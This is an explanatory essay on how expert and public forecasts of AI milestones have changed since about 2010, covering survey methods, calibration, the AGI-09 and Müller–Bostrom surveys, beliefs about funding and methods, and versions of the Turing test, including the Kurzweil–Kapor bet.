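# How expected dates for AI milestones have changed since 2010, and what this shows about forecasting AI progress

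## What a milestone forecast is

A milestone forecast is an estimate of when an AI system will first do a specific thing, such as drive a truck, write a bestselling novel or pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from conversation whether a hidden partner is a machine. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists surveys that asked for such forecasts, the earliest from 1972. That survey had 67 participants, mostly computer scientists. Fewer than a third expected human-level AI by 1992, almost another third put it at 2022, and the rest put it later. Surveys became more frequent in the 2000s, and from about 2009 many of them asked for probabilities as well as dates. Enough time has passed to compare many of the answers with what happened.

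In one case the gap is very wide. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences when AI would solve an unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI solved one of the seven in September 2026. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found by working with Claude, the company's AI model (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

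The forecast of 2054 was off by 28 years and may well have been a bad one. Judging it also requires knowing how likely the researchers thought an earlier solution was, and what they would have counted as a solution.

### Achievement, date, probability and rule

A complete forecast consists of a description of the achievement, a date, the probability that the achievement will happen by that date, and a rule for deciding whether it did. Many well-known forecasts lack at least one of these.

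Forecasts often give a date without a probability. AI Impacts lists three surveys from 2005 to 2007 that asked only when human-level AI would arrive. Their median answers were 2085, some time after 2056, and 2030 to 2050. A participant who answered "2085" may have meant the year by which the chance reaches 50%, the single most likely year, or a year by which they would feel fairly sure. These dates can differ widely. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, and many readers took its title as the date by which its writers expected human-level AI. The writers later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Both can be true, because 2027 can have a higher probability than any other single year while all the later years together have a probability of more than half.

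Descriptions vary even more. In the surveys that AI Impacts collected, "human-level" could mean a machine "functionally equivalent to the human brain", or one able to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. For a 2009 survey at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as broadly capable as a person), the catalogue uses the date for passing the Turing test. The abbreviation HLMI stands for "human-level machine intelligence" in some surveys and "high-level machine intelligence" in others. A table of all these dates is useful, but its rows refer to different events. Some descriptions also include a condition. AI Impacts has told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", so if a war halted research, their forecasts would be void rather than wrong.

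The last part, the rule, sets the criteria for what forecasters call resolution, the decision on whether and when the event happened. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, has a strict rule. The AI system must be "operating independently", and its proof must appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. A strict reader could refuse to count the Riemann proof under either requirement. Alpöge worked with Claude, and instead of a conventional paper he released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

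The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, applied a different rule. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria: the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem it proves matches that statement, and the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, several independent checking programs accepted the proof, and the communities certified it within about a day. Under their criteria, the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026. Under the Metaculus rule, the same proof might not count for years, if ever, and a forecaster's score would change as a result.

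### What the 10%, 50% and 90% years describe

Suppose that in 2020 a researcher forecasts when an AI system will write a crime novel that sells a million copies. She gives it a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2025, 50% by the end of 2035 and 90% by the end of 2070. She has therefore assigned 10% to the period up to the end of 2025, 40% to the next ten years, 40% to the 35 years after that, and 10% to later or never.

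Now suppose the novel appears in 2029, six years before her 50% year. That is consistent with her forecast, because she gave the decade in which it appeared a 40% chance, as much as she gave any other stretch, though a newspaper could report that AI had beaten the expert's prediction. A novel in 2023 should have surprised her, since she gave that less than a 10% chance, but someone who states 10% chances honestly should be surprised like this about one time in ten. A novel in 2029 would count much more strongly against a second researcher who had the same 50% year but was more sure of it, and gave only a 10% chance by 2033.

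Quoting only a forecast's median date loses this information. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey, in which the combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. On Metaculus, 17 forecasters put the median date for a Millennium Prize solution at December 2035, with a 26.5% chance that it would come before 2030. A solution in 2026 would therefore be nine years ahead of their median date but within the period to which they gave that 26.5% chance. Before deciding how large the error was in the researchers' 2054 date, one would want to know the year by which they gave a 10% chance.

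A single event can seldom refute a probability, so forecasts are usually tested for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequencies of events. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. If the researcher in the example had dated twenty milestones, about ten should arrive before her 50% years and about two before her 10% years. If seventeen arrived before her 50% years, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation. With unrelated milestones, a well-calibrated forecaster would see seventeen or more arrive that early only about one time in 800.

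AI milestones are related, though, because faster chips or a better training method will bring many of them forward together. Seventeen early arrivals may therefore reflect a single misjudgement about the pace of the field. In addition, a milestone with a 50% year of 2054 can only have arrived early or not have arrived yet in 2026, so a list of surprises drawn from milestones already reached will tend to make the forecasts look too late. A fair check includes every milestone in the survey, even those still unmet, and compares the probability the forecast gave to each one arriving by the date of the check with whether it did. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between probability and outcome.

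A group forecast also requires combining individual answers. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent. They gave half the respondents the probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half the years and asked for probabilities. The choice between these two formats shifts the answers. They then fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution, which can have a long tail of late dates) to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The group's median date is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

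The choice of average can matter a good deal. Suppose three of five researchers have a 50% year of 2035, and the other two see no chance before 2100. The median of the five 50% years is 2035. But averaging the five probabilities gives only 30% in 2035, and that average reaches 50% before 2100 only if the first three researchers become about 83% sure by then. "The median researcher expects 2035" and "researchers give it a 30% chance by 2035" would both be accurate reports. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that readers should treat the forecasts as "rough estimates", which seems about right for numbers that depend this much on how one combines them.

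### Expected date and expected order

Forecast dates also give evidence of how hard people thought a milestone was. One sign is the date itself, since a milestone forecast for 2054 seemed far beyond what today's researchers could do. The other is the milestone's place in the expected order, whatever the dates.

A group can predict the order of milestones well and their dates badly, or the reverse. Suppose one group expects milestones A, B and C in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and they arrive in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The order is right, but every date is wrong, the last by 24 years. Suppose another group expects them in 2030, 2031 and 2032, and they arrive in the reverse order over the same three years, so no date is off by more than two years. The first group understood which problems were harder for AI but misjudged the speed of progress, while the second got the speed about right but not the relative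 difficulty. The first group's forecast would probably be more useful for deciding which jobs or safeguards to worry about first, and the second's for setting a deadline.

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave all but six of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being possible for AI within ten years. Those 33 tasks included folding laundry and beating people in a five-kilometre race through city streets with a two-legged robot. The six more distant tasks included solving a Millennium Prize problem and installing the wiring in a house. Respondents therefore expected machines to manage the laundry and the race before the mathematics, and that order could prove right or wrong regardless of whether the dates were accurate.

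Comparisons between tasks with close forecast dates deserve less weight. Each respondent gave dates for only four of the 39 tasks, so the order comes from comparing the answers of different people, around 250 for each task. The dates for 33 tasks fall within a ten-year span, so many tasks next to each other on the list are only months apart.

### Feasible, demonstrated and in common use

People often disagree about whether a forecast came true because they have different events in mind. Reaching a milestone can mean that something is feasible, that someone has demonstrated it, or that it is in common use, and these events can be years apart.

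AI Impacts asks when tasks will be feasible. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible once at least one of the best-resourced labs would need less than a year to build a system that does it, whether or not any lab would want to. This makes the forecasts hard to resolve, because nobody can observe what a lab could have done. A public demonstration shows that a task was feasible by that day, and perhaps up to a year earlier, since the definition allows a lab a year of work. The lack of a demonstration is much weaker evidence that a task was not feasible. Labs have little commercial reason to build a system that beats professionals at every Atari game, or they may have built one and kept it private. Anyone who scores the forecasts only on public achievements will therefore tend to date milestones too late.

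The survey's two broadest milestones have similar definitions. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which machines, without human help, can do any task better than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The group forecasts put HLMI in 2047 and FAOL in 2116, 69 years apart. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, one would expect the two dates to be nearly the same, so much of the gap may come from the wording.

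Even specialists forget the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". That would make 2116 a forecast about employers, regulators and customers as well as machines, but under the survey's wording, machines could reach the milestone while nearly everyone still had a job. The difference already matters. Todd found that most recent forecasts of what AI systems could do were too slow, but that most forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026.

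### Who makes the forecasts

Four kinds of forecaster supply most of the dates. AI researchers know the technology first-hand, but Grace and colleagues caution that they may lack general forecasting skill. Superforecasters are people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world events, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as "skilled generalist forecasters". Company leaders see systems before release and have a commercial interest in optimism. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Most members of the public have no special knowledge of AI, and survey organisers use their answers mainly for comparison.

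For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions in monthly surveys. Its experts include economists and technologists as well as computer scientists, so they are a broader group than the published researchers whom AI Impacts surveys. In spring 2026, the institute asked when an AI system would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the public by 2037.

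## What experts and the public expected around 2010

The most detailed milestone forecasts from around 2010 come from 21 attendees of the second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-09) in Washington DC. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed them with a paper questionnaire in March 2009. A magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), gave the highlights, and a journal paper, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), followed.

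### The AGI-09 survey

Eleven of the 21 respondents were academics, including six doctoral students. Six were lead researchers, three at independent AI research organisations and three at information technology organisations. Two were researchers at large companies, and the other two were a senior administrator at a non-profit organisation and a software patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research at the time. Their answers were not anonymous, and the response rate is unknown.

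The questionnaire covered four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (eight or nine years old), doing Nobel-quality science, and reaching superhuman intelligence. Some respondents asked which version of the Turing test to consider. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the organisers told them to think of an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks.

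For each milestone, respondents gave a best guess and the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of reaching it. The organisers treated the best guess as the 50% year, though one respondent seems to have meant something else by it. Respondents answered twice, once assuming unchanged funding and once assuming a huge increase. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports that 18 of the 21 later answered follow-up questions by email.

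The table shows the median of individual answers, assuming no extra funding. The first three rows come from *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011). For superhuman intelligence, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives only the middle date.

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade schoolwork | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
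| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Superhuman intelligence | – | 2045 | – |

The 10% year is 2020 for both the schoolwork and the Nobel-quality science. This suggests that respondents saw a small chance that somebody would soon find out how to build a general mind, which would reach all the milestones at about the same time. If they had expected AI to progress from schoolwork to Nobel-quality science over decades, the two dates would probably have been further apart.

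The 21 respondents disagreed widely. Fifteen expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2040s, according to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a blog post with the same title as the magazine article. About nine of them put it only ten to twenty years away. A third of the respondents expected Nobel-quality science by the end of the 2020s. One thought that within thirty years computers could do virtually all the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers "for pennies an hour". Eleven expected superhuman intelligence by the end of the 2040s, and nine answered "never". The median of 2045 would have been "never" if just two of those eleven had given that answer instead.

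The experts also disagreed about the order of the milestones, though none expected superhuman intelligence to come before the others. Even the most pessimistic gave at least a 10% chance that AI would reach some of the milestones within a few decades. Baum and colleagues concluded that the possibility of human-level AI in the near term deserved serious consideration.

### What other groups expected

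Three years earlier, a larger audience had been much more doubtful. AI@50 was held at Dartmouth College in 2006, fifty years after the summer meeting there that gave the field its name. The conference brought together the surviving participants of that meeting, other prominent researchers and graduate students with US military research funding. The organisers did not publish the results of the votes held there, but *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) later included some of them. One multiple-choice question was about the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 votes, 50 (41%) were for "more than 50 years" and another 50 for "never". Only nine people thought it could happen within 25 years.

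AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports two reasons to discount this, both from Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who has written on AI forecasting: many of the voters were probably students, and some may have taken the question to include consciousness. Other votes from the same day support the second reason. The organisers also asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and only 15 of 110 voters (14%) said never. On a similar question about the brain's basic operations, 21% said never. Many voters seem to have thought machines could eventually simulate human thought but balked at the words "every other aspect".

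Bruce Klein, a futurist and entrepreneur, got a very different result from an online survey in 2007. He asked "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?", which presupposes that it will, and received 888 answers with a median somewhere between 2030 and 2050. Klein's site was called AGI-World, and AI Impacts could establish little about the respondents except that they were his acquaintances. Sandberg and Bostrom describe the survey as "dominated by AI optimists". With 888 answers, the median is unlikely to be due to chance, but Klein's own circle largely determined who responded, and a larger sample of the same circle would not have corrected that bias.

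None of these groups represents the general public, and good figures for the public around 2010 are scarce. Comments on Slashdot, a technology news site, offer some anecdotal evidence. A user called destinyland posted the AGI-09 results there in *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, which drew 979 comments. One reader recalled hearing exactly the same words fifty years earlier. Another refused to take any prediction about AI seriously until computers could reliably manage their own device drivers. A third called human-level AI inevitable, but "absolutely not" coming soon.

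Lay people do not always expect later dates than researchers. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, surveyed 548 readers of The Conversation, a news and comment website, and 301 experts in AI and robotics. The median reader gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2039. The median year was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for robotics experts. The readers had just finished an article about a computer beating top poker players, which may have led them to give earlier dates.

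In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom ran the period's largest survey of specialists, emailing about 550 people in four groups and receiving 170 answers. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. AI Impacts later used a more demanding definition of the same term, which covers every task and also considers cost. For each of three probabilities, respondents chose the year by which they thought such a machine would be that likely to exist, between 2012 and 5000, or ticked "never".

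| Group | Answers | Response rate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Greek Association for AI | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

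The four groups largely agreed on the year by which AI had a 10% chance of arriving, but their answers spanned ten years for a 50% chance and 28 years for a 90% chance. They disagreed mostly about how long AI might take if progress was slow, and very little about how soon it might arrive.

The bottom row looks more optimistic than the answers were, for two reasons. First, Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. Only seven people ticked "never" for the 50% chance, but 28 did for the 90% chance, so counting them would push the 90% date later than 2075. Second, the AGI attendees supplied 42% of the answers, which pulled the overall 50% year down to their own 2040, so the quoted claim that "experts say 2040" largely reflects one conference. In a smaller survey at an Oxford conference in 2011, which included some of the same people as AGI-09, the 50% year was 2050.

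### Why an AGI conference favours early dates

In 2009 most AI researchers worked on narrow problems such as recognising speech or planning routes. People who went to an AGI conference worked on general intelligence or were at least interested in it. AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect this group to predict early dates. Someone who thinks human-level AI is 200 years away has little reason to make a career of it, so the field attracts those who think it is near. People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

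A third effect comes from who is surveyed and who responds. About two-thirds of the AGI conference delegates answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, compared with under a third of everyone they approached, and Walsh suspected that this enthusiasm went with earlier predicted dates. He therefore left AGI conferences out of his own survey, kept the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, and got the 2061 and 2065 medians from researchers. The AGI attendees cannot account for the whole gap between those dates and Müller and Bostrom's 2040, since even the most-cited authors in the earlier survey had said 2050. Walsh also made respondents pick from a short list of years, which may have affected their answers.

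Other surveys and comparisons show the same pattern, with people focused on AGI giving earlier dates than other AI researchers. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports that nearly half of the 60 people who responded to an email survey at the 2011 AGI conference expected AGI before 2030, though each respondent could define AGI as they liked. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed three conferences in 2018, attendees of the one on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than attendees of the two mainstream conferences. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares public statements and finds that the most optimistic AGI researchers gave dates about five years earlier than the most optimistic of the other AI researchers. Among the least optimistic in each group, the gap was sixty years or more.

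AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that bias probably accounts for at most about two decades of the gap between the two kinds of researcher. This is a maximum because some of the gap may reflect knowledge instead. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* suggests that AGI research may have been very promising, and that the people closest to it would have been the first to notice.

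Later events make it harder to argue that bias led the group to give dates that were too early. AI systems could do third-grade schoolwork well before 2030. The Riemann hypothesis was proved 19 years before the median 50% year for Nobel-quality science, if mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, is counted. On these two milestones, the group's dates were too late. Nobody asked mainstream AI researchers about the same four milestones in 2009, but judging by the other surveys, they would have given later dates and missed by more.

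This does not show that the AGI researchers understood the problem better, because anyone inclined to give early dates will look accurate when a field speeds up. A better test is whether they expected what caused the speedup, and their record on money and methods is rather mixed.

### What they thought money would do

AGI-09 respondents also answered a second version of each question, in which they imagined $100 billion a year going into AGI research and development. Most thought this would bring the milestones forward by only a few years. AI Impacts notes that a typing error changed the sum to $1 billion in some of the questions. This may partly explain the small effect, since some respondents may have taken the lower figure at face value.

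Still, judging by their written comments, many of them almost certainly meant it. They thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated and capable researchers, which money could not produce on demand. One wrote that AGI "requires more theoretical study than real investment". Another expected AI to grow out of successive generations of tools, each of which would need time to mature even in a crash programme. Some thought huge sums would slow progress, because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration or a rich establishment would suppress dissenting views. Several pointed to well-funded efforts that had followed a single approach and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s. They favoured modest grants for many groups with different ideas.

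Goertzel and colleagues thought these views "very likely sincere", since the people expressing them stood to gain most from the money. This reasoning is reasonable but incomplete, because researchers in a small field might also expect most of a $100 billion budget to go to somebody else's approach, and many said that funders would not target it wisely.

One respondent wrote in another blog post called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (April 2010) that the right people could develop AGI in ten years for well under $500 million, on top of what the world would spend anyway on electronics and narrower AI. He thought a well-designed project with $2 to 4 billion would almost certainly succeed. He would have started by giving several teams $10 to 30 million each, then moved money towards whichever did best.

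Actual spending has far exceeded the survey's hypothetical budget. eWeek's *Billions of Dollars Wasted?* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that large AI companies would invest $371 billion in data centres and computing in 2025, and a projection of more than $525 billion a year by 2032. Allowing for inflation, the 2025 figure is about two and a half times the survey's $100 billion. The two sums are not fully comparable, because data centres also serve paying customers and run ordinary software, while the survey's money was all for research. Many researchers still doubted in 2025 that the spending would lead to AGI, and the eWeek article reports that 76% of AI researchers in a survey considered AGI unrealistic.

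The AGI-09 respondents cannot blame their late dates on unexpected funding. They also gave dates for a scenario in which general AI received $100 billion a year, and these were only a few years earlier than their dates for ordinary funding. Actual spending was far below $100 billion a year for most of the years after 2009, so the world resembled the ordinary-funding scenario until the 2020s, then moved abruptly towards the other. The fastest progress came during and after that change, which is hard to reconcile with the view that money matters little.

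### What they thought would work

Baum and the Goertzels also asked which technical approach would reach human-level AI first. The options included neural networks, evolutionary learning, probability theory, logic that allows for uncertainty, nonlinear dynamics, mathematical theory and a large store of hand-coded knowledge. A strong majority chose another option, an "integrative design" that combined several of these. No single technique had more than a few supporters, though probability theory had the most.

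Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose as many approaches as they liked from a longer list. Cognitive science was the most common choice at 47.9%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures (which combine separate modules for memory, reasoning and perception) and algorithms from neuroscience, at 42% each. Artificial neural networks had 39.6%, faster computing hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. Almost a third chose methods not yet known, and 17.8% thought no method would ever work.

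The three ingredients in the middle of that list turned out to be the main ones. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strength of those connections by running the network on examples and correcting its errors. The basic idea was decades old in 2009. Over the following years, researchers learned that the same kind of network kept improving, often on tasks nobody had specially prepared it for, as they made it larger and gave it more examples. Both changes require more computation, which costs money, so a laboratory could buy progress to a degree that hardly anyone at AGI-09 had thought possible.

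The computation used in AI grew much faster than a forecaster in 2009 would have predicted by projecting the improvement of chips. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 40% a year. In an OpenAI chart that Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed their respondents, the computation behind landmark AI systems doubled every 3.5 months over the six years to 2018, or grew about elevenfold a year. Better chips explain only a small part of the difference. Most of it came from spending more to use many more chips for each system and run them for longer. Growth that fast could not continue indefinitely and has since slowed, but it has remained several times faster than Moore's law.

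The missed dates and the answers on funding plausibly have a common cause. People who believe that AI progress depends on new theoretical insights will date the milestones by guessing when those insights will come, and may well say 2040. If they instead believe that a known method improves with scale, they will ask how fast it can be scaled up and how much investors will pay. Very few people were asking that in 2009, when there was barely any evidence to justify it.

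AI researchers have since attributed much of the field's progress to cheaper computing. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the large survey of published researchers that produced the 2054 date for a major mathematical problem, asked how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade if one of five inputs had been half as large. The inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, training data, funding and progress in algorithms. For computing, "half" was measured on a logarithmic scale, so that costs would have fallen by a factor of 5, for example, instead of 20. In the 2023 round, respondents thought that the smaller fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, but that halving any of the inputs would have reduced it considerably.

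The respondents formed these opinions in hindsight, after watching large models succeed. The five inputs also overlap, since funding pays for computing and researchers, and researchers write the algorithms, so one cannot add up the answers to find what share of the progress came from computing. But the answers differ greatly from the AGI-09 view that AI needed theory more than investment.

### Where they were partly right

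Small groups produced several of the decisive ideas. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Their success did more than any other to turn the field towards neural networks, and it came only weeks before Müller and Bostrom sent out their first questionnaires. In 2017 a team of eight, mostly at Google, described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Neither project needed anything like $100 billion, and both fit the respondents' picture of a few capable people making a breakthrough. But the transformer was valuable largely because it made good use of very large amounts of computation. Finding out how far that would go took companies with enormous budgets, which the respondents'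 picture leaves out.

The respondents may also have been right about 2009 itself, though nobody tried a massive programme then, so we don't know what it would have achieved. A government with $100 billion to spend that year would have asked senior experts what to fund, and the experts favoured combined designs, cognitive science and probability theory. It might have built another Fifth Generation project. Investors put large sums into neural networks after the networks had started to win contests, and they put in more each time a larger model did better than the last. A planner in 2009 would not have had those results as a guide. The blogger's scheme of funding several teams and then backing the most successful describes fairly well how the industry came to spend its money, though he was wrong about the amount by a factor of at least several hundred.

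Their preference for combined systems is harder to score, but I think it would be generous to call it more than half right. The integrative designs on the questionnaire combined different paradigms, with logic, evolutionary learning or hand-coded knowledge each supplying part of the intelligence. In 2026 systems, one very large network supplies most of the intelligence and uses the other components as tools. A language model may search the web, write and run programs, and send its reasoning to separate software for checking. Somebody who predicted in 2009 that learning and logic would work together could still reasonably claim some success. A mathematician working with a neural network proved the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof checker built on formal logic confirmed the proof.

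The experts were more accurate about the role of robotics. A few AGI-09 respondents were convinced that robotics would lead to AGI fairly soon, but the rest thought AI probably didn't need it. Only 4.1% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents picked robotics as an approach that would contribute most. The systems that have since reached milestones before the dates predicted in 2009 have no bodies and learned mainly from text and images.

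## The Turing test: what was forecast and what was passed

The median AGI-09 respondent gave machines a 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2040. In 2025 two researchers at the University of California San Diego ran a controlled version in which judges picked a language model as the human more often than they picked the real person competing with it. The test has many versions, which differ so much that Alan Turing, who invented it, gave dates about fifty years apart for two of them. The 2025 result looks like a pass 15 years early, but it may not be the kind of pass the respondents were forecasting.

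### Turing's game and his two forecasts

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a party game in which a man and a woman answer written questions from another room, and an interrogator tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. In the usual modern version, the machine competes with a person of either sex, and the interrogator must say which is human.

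Turing set no time limit or pass percentage for this comparison. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) ran the party game 37 times at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand to find out what pass mark it would give. The interrogators were right in 16 games, or 43%, which can't be distinguished from guessing in so small a sample. On that evidence, a machine passes Turing's comparison when interrogators do no better than chance against it.

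Turing's forecast used a lower standard. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questioning, so a machine would cause a wrong answer at least 30% of the time. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of chatbots that imitate particular people, points out that these figures belong only to the prediction. Many people have since taken them for the rules of the test.

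Turing expected machines to reach the five-minute, 30% standard around 2000, but in a 1952 BBC radio discussion he gave a much later date for a harder test. The mathematician Max Newman, another speaker, described a test with "no questions barred", and Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in it, which means 2052 at the earliest. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who worked with Temtsin on the New Zealand experiment, recounts this in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

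### Length, parties, judges and pass mark

A longer conversation gives a machine more chances to make a revealing mistake. The number of parties also affects the result. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is a person, so a trusting judge can call everyone human. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that after five minutes judges took GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for a person 54% of the time. They judged real people to be human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 passed if the pass mark was 50%, but not if it had to match real people. A three-party test avoids this ambiguity because the judge has to choose which of two partners is the person and which is the machine. If judges choose the machine as the person half the time, they cannot tell the two apart.

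Judges also vary in skill. Turing said in 1952 that they should not be experts on machines, but some organisers have chosen judges for their ability to identify machines.

| Version | Questioning time | Set-up | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast for about 2000 | 5 minutes | Machine against one person | Judges wrong at least 30% of the time |
| Turing's own comparison | No limit given | Machine against one person | Judges wrong as often as in the man–woman game |
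| Loebner Prize silver medal, 1991–2019 | 5 to 25 minutes | Machine against one person | Half the judges fooled |
| AGI-09, for respondents who asked | 1 hour | Not specified | Not specified |
| Kurzweil and Kapor's bet | 2 hours per candidate | Machine against three people | Two of three judges fooled, plus a ranking |

Nobody ever won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. In the AGI-09 survey, the milestone was carrying on a conversation well enough to pass as a human. The organisers told only the respondents who asked that the conversation would last an hour, so the others may have had different versions of the test in mind.

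### The bet on 2029

The strictest version in the table comes from a bet. In 2002 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the $20,000 stakes will go to the organisation the winner named (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The judges then say whether each candidate is human and rank the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is a person, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. The second condition is harder, since a computer that all three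 judges accepted as human could still fail by ranking as the least human of the four.

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that people draw on bodies, senses and emotions that a computer lacks. He thought most of the knowledge people gain this way is tacit and has never been written down, so a machine could not learn it from books. He accepted that a computer might get a perfect score in a school exam or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which depend on recalling facts, but he thought a smart judge would expose it by asking about human experience.

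Kurzweil based his date on trends. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises his argument that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, that models of the brain would follow, and that by the end of the 2020s hardware and software would be good enough to reproduce human intelligence. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil answered the point about bodies by saying that machines would have them too, in real and virtual reality.

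Kurzweil may win, but mostly not for the reasons he gave. The language models that do well in Turing tests have no bodies and do not copy a scanned brain. They learned mainly from text, which Kapor thought would never be enough. Kapor did note that Kurzweil also expected machines to learn by reading scanned books, and this was closer to what happened.

The bet is still open. A member of the three-person committee that oversees it can call for a test at any time by paying for it, and the rules provide for a final test in 2029. Matthew_Barnett (2020) asked on Metaculus, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, whether an AI would pass under the bet's terms. In October 2025, forecasters there gave it an 85% chance.

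### Eugene Goostman

Kurzweil could have claimed victory in 2014, when the organisers of an event marking sixty years since Turing's death announced that a chatbot had passed the Turing test. The chatbot, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations. Kurzweil rejected the claim, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he posted a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot to show how poor it was. *Ray Kurzweil and others say Turing test not passed* recalls that he had predicted such claims years before, writing that "these early claims will be debunked by knowledgeable observers, probably including myself".

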